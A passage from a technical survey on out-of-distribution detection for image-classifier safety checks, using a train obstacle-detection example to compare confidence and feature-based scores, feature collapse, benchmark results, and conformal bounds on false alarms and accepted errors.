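| Distance to second-nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 5.4 | B |
| Share of features outside μ ± 2σ | 0 | 0.5 | B |

Every score computed from logits or probabilities, including the softmax centroid distance, ranks image A as more suspicious, while every score computed from features ranks image B as more suspicious. A box monitor with one box per class would reject both, because the first feature is at least 3 in every training car but 2.5 in image A.

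Both rankings are partly justified. If the network is well calibrated, the prediction for A has about a 38% chance of being wrong, which is a good reason to reject it even though the image is fairly familiar. The prediction for B is certainly wrong because no class fits, but any confidence threshold that rejects B also rejects A.

### High confidence far from the data

Image B is a small example of what Hein and colleagues proved about inputs far from the training data. If its first feature rises from 10 to 20, the network's confidence increases even more, though the image is now further from every training image. Energy makes this worse because it scores inputs with large logits as more familiar.

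Confidence measures how clearly the features favour one class over the others. Li and colleagues argue that this differs from the probability that an image comes from another distribution. A familiar image can be hard to label, and an unfamiliar one can have exactly the features that distinguish one class from the rest.

Softmax can also hide disagreement between several networks. Valentin points out that each network may produce very large values on an unfamiliar input, which softmax maps to nearly 1. If the networks favour the same class, their outputs hardly differ.

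### Feature collapse

A distance score would catch image B, but only because the network gave B unusual features. Feature collapse occurs when a network maps a new kind of input to the same features as a familiar one. Suppose image C shows a skip on the roadside, and the invented network gives it the features (4, 0), the same as the average car. Its Mahalanobis distance is 0 and its top probability is 0.98. No score computed from these features or logits can distinguish C from a typical car.

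This happens because training rewards a network only for separating the classes in its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, since nothing in training required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

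They also estimated how much of the problem a better distance could solve. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which a real check could not do. Even this classifier could not completely separate the harder OOD sets from the familiar images. They treat the remaining error as a limit for all feature-based scores, although a non-linear classifier might do somewhat better. They also restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in feature space that best revealed the OOD images, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, choosing these directions required examples of the OOD images, and directions chosen for one OOD set often worked badly on another.

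On the train, feature collapse could hide the most dangerous errors, which are missed obstacles. The network has to separate only two classes, so an object that activates none of its learned obstacle features may get the same features as an empty track. The network would then report a clear track with high confidence, and the image would be close to the training images of empty track. Neither score would flag the error, because both depend on the same collapsed features that made the network miss the obstacle.

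Valentin states a condition that would rule out collapse. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the distance between their features must stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

$$\underline{C}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; \overline{C}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side prevents different inputs from landing on the same point, and the right side prevents a small change in the input from moving the features a long way. But the input distance has to reflect differences in meaning, and nobody has a good general definition of those. Measured in pixels, a passing cloud can change an image of the track far more than a distant person on the rails does. A condition on pixel distances may therefore preserve the effect of the cloud but almost none of the effect of the person.

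Developers can encourage this property during training by penalising features that react too little or too much to changes in the input, but Valentin reports that this is unstable in practice. Limiting how much each layer stretches distances is easier. Developers can also use a reversible network, which he considers too restrictive and resource-intensive for his landing system. He also proposes a test in which developers choose a known quantity, such as the aircraft's sideways offset from the runway, remove the images with the highest and lowest tenth of its values, and retrain the network. The network passes if at most 2% of the removed images get an output within the range that covers 98% of the training images. This tests for collapse only along the chosen quantity and gives no evidence about kinds of object that nobody thought to remove.

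### Failures shared with the network

Engineers want a safety monitor to fail independently of the component it monitors. Scores computed from the network's own features or outputs cannot be fully independent, because whatever distorts the features also distorts the score, as strong noise did in the runway experiment. Checks that work directly on the image avoid this dependence, and so does a separately trained network, such as the autoencoder that researchers have tried on railway images. But an independent check can still be poor at finding errors, as the runway results in fog showed.

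Two scores from the same network are only partly independent. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) splits the features into a part that points along the output weights of the predicted class and a remainder. It combines an energy score with a score for whether the remainder points in the direction usual for that class, so an image can stand out on either score. Yang, Kim and Bahk describe the failures of the two scores as approximately independent, but the scores have a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40, and feature collapse would affect both.

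Retraining the network changes its features, and with them the class means, neighbours and normal ranges that the check uses, even if the check's code stays the same. Developers then have to recompute all of these and repeat the check's tests.

### Comparisons between scores

Most comparisons report the AUROC, and many also report the share of OOD images that a check accepts when its threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

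Yang and colleagues tested 16 existing scores on five networks, each with eight OOD image sets. Two of the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and three on ImageNet. ResNet and WideResNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The average AUROC, in percent, varied greatly for some scores:

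| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |

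The nearest-neighbour distance was the best of these scores on ResNet-18 but worse than chance on ViT. Yang and colleagues point to hubness, an effect in high-dimensional spaces where a few training points become the nearest neighbours of very many others, so that OOD images seem close to the training data. Mahalanobis++ was the most consistent of the five scores, but its scaling would be a disadvantage for image B, whose features differ from those of the average car only in length.

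The most systematic comparison of this kind is by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested 20 scores on a convolutional network, VGG-13, and on a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They used four training sets of small images, several training methods and five random starting points for each combination of network and method. They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model that relates images to text. Because one score can beat another by chance, they looked for groups of scores that statistical tests could not distinguish from the best one.

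| Task | Best scores on VGG-13 | Best scores on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors on familiar images | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near OOD | Energy, maximum logit | Mixed, no single family |
| Middle OOD | Energy and scores using class directions or boundaries | Reconstruction error of the features |
| Far OOD | Scores using class directions, boundaries or neighbours | Mainly scores for the part of the features that training data do not explain |

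Reconstruction error here means how badly a few typical patterns in the training features reproduce the features of a new image. The study concludes that the geometry of the features matters more than the design of the score. It tested scores mainly on two networks, with images much smaller than those of a train camera, and left out ODIN and the plain nearest-neighbour distance. The best score changed with the network and the strength of the shift, which agrees with the results on ImageNet, but the scores that did best in this study may not do best in other settings.

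If feature geometry determines which score works, developers might be able to choose one without OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly each class clusters around its mean and how evenly the classes spread out. They trained a model on these measurements from VGG-13 to predict a shortlist of good scores, then applied it to another convolutional network, ResNet-18. Compared with always using the single best score, the best score on the shortlist came 51% closer to the best possible result for near shifts and 84% closer for far ones. A developer would still have to pick one score from the shortlist, which usually had four to six. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not test whether the model transfers from a convolutional network to a transformer.

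Training alone can also change which scores rank highest. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 scores on 56 networks with the same design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. The type of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of training method and score explained another 21%. Some of the highest-ranked scores did best on the network with standard training and much worse on others. Training methods that raised accuracy above the standard network's 76% tended to make OOD detection slightly worse.

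Krumpl and colleagues also tested how well the scores detect the network's own errors, separately from OOD detection. Maximum softmax distinguished right from wrong predictions on familiar images with an AUROC of 84.8%, compared with 63.2% for nearest-neighbour distance. GRAM, which uses correlations between activations in many layers, reached 50.0%, no better than chance, although it was among the most consistent OOD detectors. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that earlier research found the same trade-off. Replacing softmax with a better OOD detector could increase the number of wrong predictions that the train's check accepts in ordinary conditions.

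Even the ranking of two closely related scores can depend on how the network was trained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) compares scores on a network that learns bird species in successive batches. With five batches, energy had an AUROC of 83.8% and maximum softmax 79.3%. With twenty batches, energy fell to 73.4%, while maximum softmax barely changed, at 79.6%. Outside image recognition, the scores can fail altogether. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, every detector that had no OOD examples to learn from had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance across 264 settings.

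The choice of OOD images can make the same network look excellent or poor. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, though the original annotators had given them an ImageNet label. Many show close relatives of a known class, such as another breed or species. They tested 21 scores on eight networks. At 5% false alarms, their most accurate network, a vision transformer, accepted 65% of these images with the best score, compared with 1.2% of the images in a popular set of plant photographs. With familiar scores, it accepted 67% of the ImageNet images using energy or the Mahalanobis distance, 71% using maximum softmax and 75% using nearest neighbours.

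Labelling errors can also make a check look worse than it is. Many OOD sets contain images that do show an ImageNet object, so a check is penalised for correctly accepting them. On cleaned samples of eleven popular sets, the average share of OOD images accepted fell from 22.6% to 12.2% for the same network.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight models trained on images paired with text, which can compare a picture with any list of names. Given only the names of the known classes, these models accepted 78% of the images of unfamiliar objects on average, even with the best-performing score for each model. Adding names of similar objects suggested by a language model reduced this to 59%, and adding the correct names of the unfamiliar objects reduced it to 14%. So the models' features usually contain enough information to separate known from unknown objects, and the check mainly lacks a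 description of what to look for. A railway could list objects that might lie on the track, but if its engineers can name an object in advance, they could also add it to the network's training data.

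## Setting the threshold and bounding false alarms

Most comparisons between scores use AUROC, which needs no threshold, but a deployed check needs one. The choice of threshold determines how often a train brakes unnecessarily. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to remove the safeguard. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg, 2021) cites a survey of 460 anaesthetists who had deliberately switched off an alarm device, 68% of whom gave too many false alarms as a reason.

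False alarms occur only on in-distribution images, so developers can bound their rate without any OOD images. They need a score for each image in a calibration set of in-distribution images kept out of training.

### From ranks to a guarantee

Suppose the calibration images have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a new image has score $s$. The conformal p-value of the new image is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

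A small p-value means few calibration images looked as unfamiliar as the new one. If 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, the p-value is 20/1000, or 0.02. The check rejects the prediction when $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target false alarm rate.

With 999 calibration images and a target of 5%, the check rejects when at most 49 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, which means the new score exceeds the 50th-highest calibration score. Developers can therefore store the 50th-highest score as the threshold, and the system does not have to compute p-values during operation. In general, the threshold is the $k$-th highest calibration score, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.

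The proof that this works takes a few lines. Assume that the new image is in-distribution and that the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, so their joint distribution does not depend on their order. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to be the highest, the second-highest and so on down to the lowest. Each rank $r$ has probability $1/(n+1)$. At rank $r$, exactly $r-1$ calibration scores are higher, so $p = r/(n+1)$. Therefore

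$$P(p \le \alpha) = P\big(r \le \alpha(n+1)\big) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Ties can only raise the p-value, because the formula counts equal scores as higher, so the bound still holds.

The proof does not depend on what the score measures. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use a score from a generative model, a network trained to turn random noise into images, in *The Signal in the Noise*. Running it in reverse turns a familiar image back into values that look like random noise, and the score measures how far an image's values depart from random noise. They point out that a less accurate generative model causes more missed detections but does not affect the false alarm rate. A certifier can therefore assess a claim about false alarms without understanding the network.

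Developers can also choose which images the bound covers. If they calibrate only on images that the network classifies correctly, the same proof bounds how often the check rejects correct predictions, which is closer to what railway operators mean by lost availability.

### A bound for the calibration set in use

The probability in the proof is an average over new images and over all the calibration sets developers might have drawn. A railway draws one set, computes one threshold and installs it on every train. If that set happens to contain few unusual images, the threshold is too low, and the whole fleet brakes too often until someone recalibrates. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, object to the average guarantee for the same reason and look for a bound that holds with high probability for a single calibration set.

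The quantity to bound is the realised false alarm rate $R$, the share of all in-distribution images that score above the fixed threshold. Assume that the calibration images are independent draws and that ties have probability zero. For each calibration image, take the share of all in-distribution images that score higher. These $n$ shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold is the $k$-th highest score, so $R$ is the $k$-th smallest share. It exceeds a limit $q$ exactly when fewer than $k$ of the shares are at or below $q$:

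$$P(R > q) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$$

This means that $R$ follows a Beta$(k,\, n+1-k)$ distribution, a result that Reehorst and Schniter credit to Vovk (2012). Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, and its variance is

$$\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}$$

For 999 calibration images and a target of 5%, the realised false-alarm rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is 5%, which matches the average guarantee, and its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a realised rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. About 48% give a rate above 5%, so the claim "at most 5% false alarms" has about a 52% chance of holding for the set in use.

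Developers can correct this by choosing a smaller $k$, which raises the threshold. The probability that the realised rate exceeds 5% is about 6% with $k = 40$ and about 4% with $k = 39$, so using the 39th-highest score as the threshold keeps the rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence. The average false alarm rate falls to 3.9%, so the threshold is higher than a 5% average would require. Reehorst and Schniter find the right value of $k$ by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

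The margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. The following values come from the formula above, for a limit of 5%:

| Calibration images | k for the average guarantee | Standard deviation of the realised rate | k for 95% confidence | Average rate with that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5 | 2.2 points | 2 | 2.0% |
| 999 | 50 | 0.7 points | 39 | 3.9% |
| 9,999 | 500 | 0.2 points | 464 | 4.6% |

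The 95% is the minimum probability, before the calibration images are collected, that they will produce a threshold that meets the limit. Once they are collected, the threshold either meets the limit or does not, and operating the train for longer does not correct a threshold set from an unlucky sample.

### Sample sizes for rare alarms

A false alarm rate of 5% would be useless on a train. A camera that takes ten images a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. Developers who want rare alarms need a high threshold, and the highest one that the method offers is the highest calibration score, with $k = 1$. The formula then reduces to $P(R > q) = (1-q)^n$. To keep this probability at or below $\delta$, they need

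$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-q)}$$

At 95% confidence, this gives about $3/q$ calibration images, which is 2,995 for a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 images and about 3 million for one per million. The average guarantee needs only 999 images for a target of 0.001, but there is then a 37% chance that the realised rate exceeds the target.

The calculation requires independent images, and consecutive video frames are far from independent. Three million frames from one journey may therefore provide much less evidence than three million independent images.

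Using the highest score also makes the threshold depend on a single image. If the calibration set accidentally includes one picture taken with a covered lens, that picture's score may be so high that the check rejects almost nothing. The false alarm bound would still hold, but the check would be useless. Using the second-highest score protects against one such image but raises the number of calibration images required for $q = 0.001$ from 2,995 to about 4,700.

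A different and more general tool, Hoeffding's inequality, leads to far larger numbers. For $n$ independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Bounding this probability by $\delta$ requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate for AI systems, with automatic emergency braking in cars as their example. They want to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence and note that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. A margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take more than 70,000 years to process at a million images per second. Their limit is also per operating hour, while the inequality applies to independent samples, so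 a developer would still have to convert between hours and samples.

Levy and Perl study wrong network outputs under disturbances such as glare, but the same arithmetic applies to false alarms. With the highest calibration score as the threshold, the binomial formula still requires about 4.6 billion images to show with 99% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 10⁻⁹. Hoeffding's inequality requires 500 million times as many because it has to cover every possible rate, including rates near 50%, where sample averages vary most. Its sample size grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, while that of the binomial formula grows only with $1/q$. The binomial formula is therefore the better choice for showing that a rate is close to zero.

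### Experiments that test the bounds

Umsonst and colleagues tested thresholds of this kind for detectors that monitor control systems. They required the realised false alarm rate to be within one percentage point of a 5% target, with 95% confidence. Their formula, based on the Beta distribution, gives a sample size of 2,180. The older Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error at every possible threshold at once, gives 18,460.

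Three simulations each set 1,000 thresholds and tested every threshold on a million new samples. Two drew independent scores, one from a chi-squared distribution and one from a Lévy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often. In the third, each score depended on the one before.

| Simulated scores | Thresholds outside 4–6%, with 2,180 samples | Thresholds outside 4–6%, with 18,460 samples |
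|---|---|---|
| Independent, chi-squared | 4.2% | 0% |
| Independent, Lévy | 2.4% | 0% |
| Each depends on the previous one | 34.1% | 0.3% |

The smaller sample was enough when the scores were independent. The 4.2% in that case is close to the permitted 5%, so the Beta calculation wastes little data. When the scores were dependent, a third of the thresholds missed the target range. The larger sample happened to be big enough to compensate for the dependence, but no theorem guarantees that it always will be.

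Umsonst and colleagues also recorded a real temperature controller once per second for more than four hours. The resulting scores depended strongly on each other. The researchers picked calibration samples at random from the whole recording, rather than consecutively, and tested each threshold on the rest. For the 5% target, 4.6% of 10,000 thresholds fell outside the range, so the random choice largely removed the problem. A railway needs a threshold set on one day to work on another, but the experiment gives no evidence of this because the calibration and test samples came from the same recording.

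*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on the false alarm rate for image checks that combine several scores. The bound holds for the calibration set in use, however the scores depend on each other. The check computes one p-value per score and rejects the image if any of them is small enough. Each added score makes a false alarm more likely, so the method lowers the limit for each p-value.

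They tested it on two network designs with CIFAR-10 and with SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The measured false alarm rate stayed below the bound in every setting, close to it in some cases and far below it in others. They took the 5,000 calibration images from the data sets' training portions and kept them apart from the images used to fit the scores. If the pretrained networks had learned from the calibration images, the theorem's conditions were not strictly met. As in the temperature experiment, calibration and test data had the same origin, so the results support the mathematics but do not show whether calibration images represent a railway line.

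### The price in detections

A check that never rejects anything satisfies every bound on false alarms. The method can produce such a check by accident, because the smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration images is $1/(n+1)$, or 0.001 for 999 images. If developers set a target false-alarm rate of 0.0005, the check accepts every image, including a black one from a failed camera. Ranks also cannot distinguish between images that score above the whole calibration set. In one experiment by Bomatter and colleagues, 18 test images tied at the maximum score.

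No comparable theorem bounds the share of OOD images that a check catches. Magesh and colleagues explain that such a guarantee would require prior information about every kind of OOD image that might appear, which developers do not normally have. Developers can only measure the detection rate on examples, and AUROC is a poor guide to that rate when false alarms have to be rare.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, demonstrate this with simulated scores. Two of their invented detectors both have an AUROC of 0.90. Detector A gives most anomalies moderately high scores, while detector B gives some anomalies extremely high scores and others ordinary ones. In a third, C, the anomalies follow the same bell curve as normal cases but lie three standard deviations higher, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. The share of anomalies that each would catch follows from their formulas, assuming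 that the developers know the distribution of normal scores exactly:

| False alarm rate | Detector A (AUROC 0.90) | Detector B (AUROC 0.90) | Detector C (AUROC 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 72% | 91% |
| 1% | 9% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 46% | 46% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0009% | 22% | 4% |

At one false alarm per million images, detector B catches about five times as many anomalies as detector C, although B's AUROC is much lower. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a train can use only the most extreme ones. Only a better scoring method would improve the figures in the table. More calibration data would not, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the scores on normal images.

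The stricter guarantee for a single calibration set reduces detection only slightly. Moving the threshold from the 50th-highest to the 39th-highest of 999 scores lowers the average false alarm rate from 5% to 3.9%, and Detector C would then catch about 89% of anomalies instead of 91%.

The loss can be much larger when a system tests many cases together. Hennhöfer and Preisach study batches of 1,000 cases with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest is at most $\alpha j/m$, and flags the $j$ cases with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 calibration cases and a limit of 10%, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, so the procedure flags either no cases or at least ten. If a batch contains only five anomalies, it detects 3% of them on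 average, even when the score separates them perfectly from normal cases.

They then added a correction that makes the p-values valid at every threshold simultaneously for the calibration set in use. For anomalies distributed as in detector C, the share detected fell from 56% to practically zero at 95% confidence. With 5,000 calibration cases, it fell only from 61% to 42%. A train's detector has to classify each image immediately and uses one fixed threshold, so it does not need this correction. An operator who reviews a day's recordings in one batch might need it.

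In experiments with real images, detection can vary widely at the same false alarm rate. Reehorst and Schniter used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and set the false alarm rate to 5%. Softmax confidence detected 75% of images of house numbers but only 33% of CIFAR-100 images, which are more similar to CIFAR-10. A combination of 24 scores detected 99% of the house numbers and 54% of the CIFAR-100 images. In a harder test, they withheld one CIFAR-10 class at a time from training and treated it as OOD. They had to raise the false alarm rate to 25% to get meaningful results. Their best method then detected 80% of the withheld images on average, but only 39% when the withheld class was cars.

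### Reused, selected and unrepresentative calibration data

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) gives two main conditions for the guarantee. The calibration images and a new in-distribution image must be exchangeable, and the developers must fit the score on separate data and then leave it unchanged. The second condition rules out some common anomaly detectors because their scoring rule changes after training.

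Calibrating on training images breaks the second condition. A network's outputs are usually more confident on images it was trained on, so the scores for those images are too low. The resulting threshold is also too low, and scores for new images exceed it more often than the bound allows.

Calibrating ten candidate scores on the same images and then picking one is a less obvious form of reuse. Each threshold has up to a 5% chance of breaking its bound, so the chance that at least one fails can reach 50%, and the developers may pick that one. If they allow each candidate only a 0.5% chance of failure, the total stays within 5%. For a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 images, this raises the number of calibration images required from 2,995 to 5,296. The correction covers only candidates that the developers fixed before they looked at the calibration scores. If they retrain the network after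 a disappointing first result, they need new images.

Removing calibration images because they look untypical can push the false alarm rate above its intended limit. Suppose developers remove the 20 highest-scoring of 999 images for this reason. For the remaining 979, the method sets the threshold at the 38th-highest score, which was the 58th-highest in the full set. The average false alarm rate rises from 3.9% to 5.8%, and the chance that the realised rate exceeds 5% rises from at most 5% to about 86%. Developers may exclude images that violate the written operating conditions, but only by a rule that does not depend on the score, and the system must apply the same rule during operation.

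Unrepresentative data are probably the greatest danger on a railway. Suppose a check rejects 3% of clear images and 43% of foggy ones. If 5% of the calibration images are foggy, the overall false alarm rate is 5%. On a line where 20% of images are foggy, the rate is 11%, and no calculation from the calibration set alone would reveal this increase. In the runway experiment, the simple OOD check also rejected 19% of the test images, which showed runways absent from the training set.

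If developers know how the conditions differ, they can give each calibration image a weight. In the fog example, each foggy image would count four times and each clear image 0.84 times, so that the weighted set has the same share of fog as the line. Developers then compute the p-value by adding up weights instead of counting images. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this restores the average guarantee for a single new image if the weights are correct. If developers have to estimate the weights, the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. Weighting also cannot make up for missing data, such as a calibration set with no foggy images.

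Even a representative calibration set bounds only the overall false-alarm rate. In the fog example, the overall rate is correctly 5%, but the rate in fog is 43%. The generative-model score of Bomatter and colleagues is similarly weak on some in-distribution images with large areas of plain background. It is very high for these images because the model fails to turn the plain areas into noise. On the train, an overcast sky or a snow-covered field might have the same effect. Developers can calibrate separately for each condition, but then they need a full calibration set for each. For a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 images, they would need 2,995 independent images in fog alone.

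### Why "false positives at 95% true positives" is not evidence

Papers on OOD detection often call the share of OOD images accepted at a 5% false alarm rate "false positives at 95% true positives". As Magesh and colleagues note of earlier work, this convention treats in-distribution images as the positives, so a "false positive" is a missed detection, though a safety engineer would naturally read it as a false alarm.

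The figure also doesn't bound false alarms. The 5% is a convention unrelated to the needs of a railway, and researchers can set the threshold on the test images themselves. Reehorst and Schniter did this for their detection rates, although they provide a method with a guarantee in the same paper. A threshold chosen this way matches the 5% on those test images by construction, but bounding the false-alarm rate on new images requires a further calculation.

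The reported rate of missed detections also depends on which OOD images the test contains. It can make the wrong check look better, because the ranking of detectors can change with the false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the simulated detector C misses 9% of anomalies and detector B misses 28%, but at one false alarm per million images, C misses 96% and B misses 78%.

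## What can be guaranteed about errors the check lets through

A bound on false alarms limits how often a train brakes on a clear track, but not how often the network misses an obstacle and the check accepts the result, which can cause a collision. Developers can bound the rate of these accepted errors on images like the ones they have labelled. For unfamiliar images, they need further assumptions or more data.

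### Errors on familiar images

The selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions. For a score $s(x)$, a threshold $\tau$, a prediction $f(x)$ and a true answer $y$, it is

$$R(\tau) = P\big(f(x) \ne y \mid s(x) \le \tau\big)$$

In the invented test of 10,000 images, the check accepted 9,821 predictions, of which 30 were wrong, so the selective risk was about 0.31%. Selective risk means little without coverage, the share of predictions the check accepts, because a check can reach a very low risk by rejecting almost everything.

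To bound the selective risk, developers need calibration images with correct labels. Suppose they fix a threshold in advance, and the check then accepts $m$ calibration images, of which the network gets $k$ wrong. If the calibration images and future images are independent draws from one distribution, $k$ follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound $U$ is the risk at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta$:

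$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} U^i (1-U)^{m-i} = \delta$$

If there are no errors, this reduces to $(1-U)^m = \delta$, the same formula as for rare false alarms. Developers need 59 accepted images without an error to show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5%, and about 30,000 to show that it is at most 0.01%.

Developers usually try many thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most predictions. They then have to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates, as they do when choosing among several scores. This is called the Bonferroni correction. With 315 candidates, it raises the required number of error-free images from 59 to 171.

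*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied this method to a ResNet-18 network that classifies 92.92% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It compared softmax confidence, entropy, the distance from an image's features to the average features of the predicted class, and a statistical combination of these three. The 315 candidates came from five scores, 21 thresholds per score, and three calibration set sizes. For each score, the table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones, and the share of test images accepted by the best rule with a certified risk of at most 5%.

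| Score | AUROC for errors | Accepted, 250 calibration images | Accepted, 500 | Accepted, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | no valid rule | no valid rule | 62.0% |
| All three combined | 0.881 | no valid rule | 67.7% | 80.6% |

With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule accepted 846, including 15 errors. The upper bound on the error rate among accepted images would be about 2.7% for a single threshold fixed in advance, and the correction raises it to 4.03%. On the test images, 2.05% of the accepted predictions were wrong. A weaker score reduces coverage because more errors remain among the images it ranks as safest. Of the 5,000 test images ranked safest by each score, 8 were misclassified under entropy and 48 under feature distance.

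The advantage of confidence over distance agrees with the results of Krumpl and colleagues on ImageNet. However, this study used a simple distance that ignores how features vary together, and all its results come from one network trained from a single random seed. Resampling the test images showed that the 0.10 gap in AUROC was much larger than chance variation between test sets, but it cannot show how much the gap would change if the network were retrained. Despite the study's title, Gogulapati ran no experiments on shifted images, and the certificates apply only to images from the same source as the calibration set.

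Selective risk is also the wrong measure of collision risk. If one image in 10,000 shows an obstacle, a network that always reports a clear track has a selective risk of only 0.01%. Developers should therefore apply the binomial bound to the fraction of all labelled obstacle images on which the network misses the obstacle and the check accepts the result.

### Familiar and unfamiliar obstacles

This rate of accepted misses has a familiar and an unfamiliar part. Let $\pi$ be the share of obstacles that are unfamiliar, $m$ the share that the network misses, and $a$ the share of these misses that the check accepts. With subscripts for familiar and unfamiliar obstacles, the rate is

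$$(1-\pi)\, m_f\, a_f + \pi\, m_u\, a_u$$

In an invented example, 1% of obstacles are unfamiliar, the network misses half of them, and the check accepts 5% of these misses. The accepted misses are then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025%, of all obstacles. The network also misses 2% of familiar obstacles, and the check accepts 90% of these misses because it looks only for unfamiliar inputs. This adds 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.9, or about 1.8%, of all obstacles.

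Familiar obstacles therefore cause almost 99% of the accepted misses, even though the network handles them much better than unfamiliar ones. The check lowers the overall rate of accepted misses from 2.48% to 1.81%, and a perfect OOD score would lower it by only another 0.025 percentage points. If the rate for each kind of obstacle stayed the same, unfamiliar obstacles would have to make up about 42% of all obstacles to cause as many accepted misses as familiar ones. To lower the overall rate much further, the developers would have to improve the network or add a check that catches its errors on familiar images.

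Developers can measure the familiar part well. If they test the system on 10,000 independent images of familiar obstacles and find 180 accepted misses, the 95% upper bound on this part is about 2.0%. The unfamiliar part depends on objects that nobody has photographed for the test. If these objects produce the same features as an empty track, the check might accept 90% of the misses instead of 5%, which would raise the unfamiliar part from 0.025% to 0.45%.

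The unfamiliar part can never exceed $\pi$, the proportion of obstacles that are of unfamiliar kinds, because at worst the network misses every unfamiliar obstacle and the check accepts every miss. An upper limit on $\pi$ would therefore bound the unfamiliar part without any assumption about the check. If a railway had independent records of 299 obstacles, all of familiar kinds, it could conclude with 95% confidence that $\pi$ was at most 1%. The conclusion would hold only while the mix of obstacles stayed the same, and a limit of 1% is still far too high for a dangerous failure.

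### Why in-distribution data are not enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether any learning method could do better using only labelled in-distribution data. They call OOD detection learnable if, given enough training images, some method's error gets as close as desired to that of the best classifier in its family. This error includes both misclassified in-distribution inputs and accepted OOD inputs. The method must achieve this for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions under consideration, with a rate of improvement that holds for all of them.

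If the in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data can follow any pair of distributions, OOD detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the classifiers in the family accept and reject the same inputs. The difficulty arises when the two distributions overlap, for example when a dark shape between the rails could be either a familiar shadow or an unknown object. Accepting such images lets some unknown objects through, and rejecting them causes false alarms. The better choice depends on how often each case occurs, but in-distribution data contain no information about the unknown objects.

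Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for distributions that do not overlap. It has three conditions:

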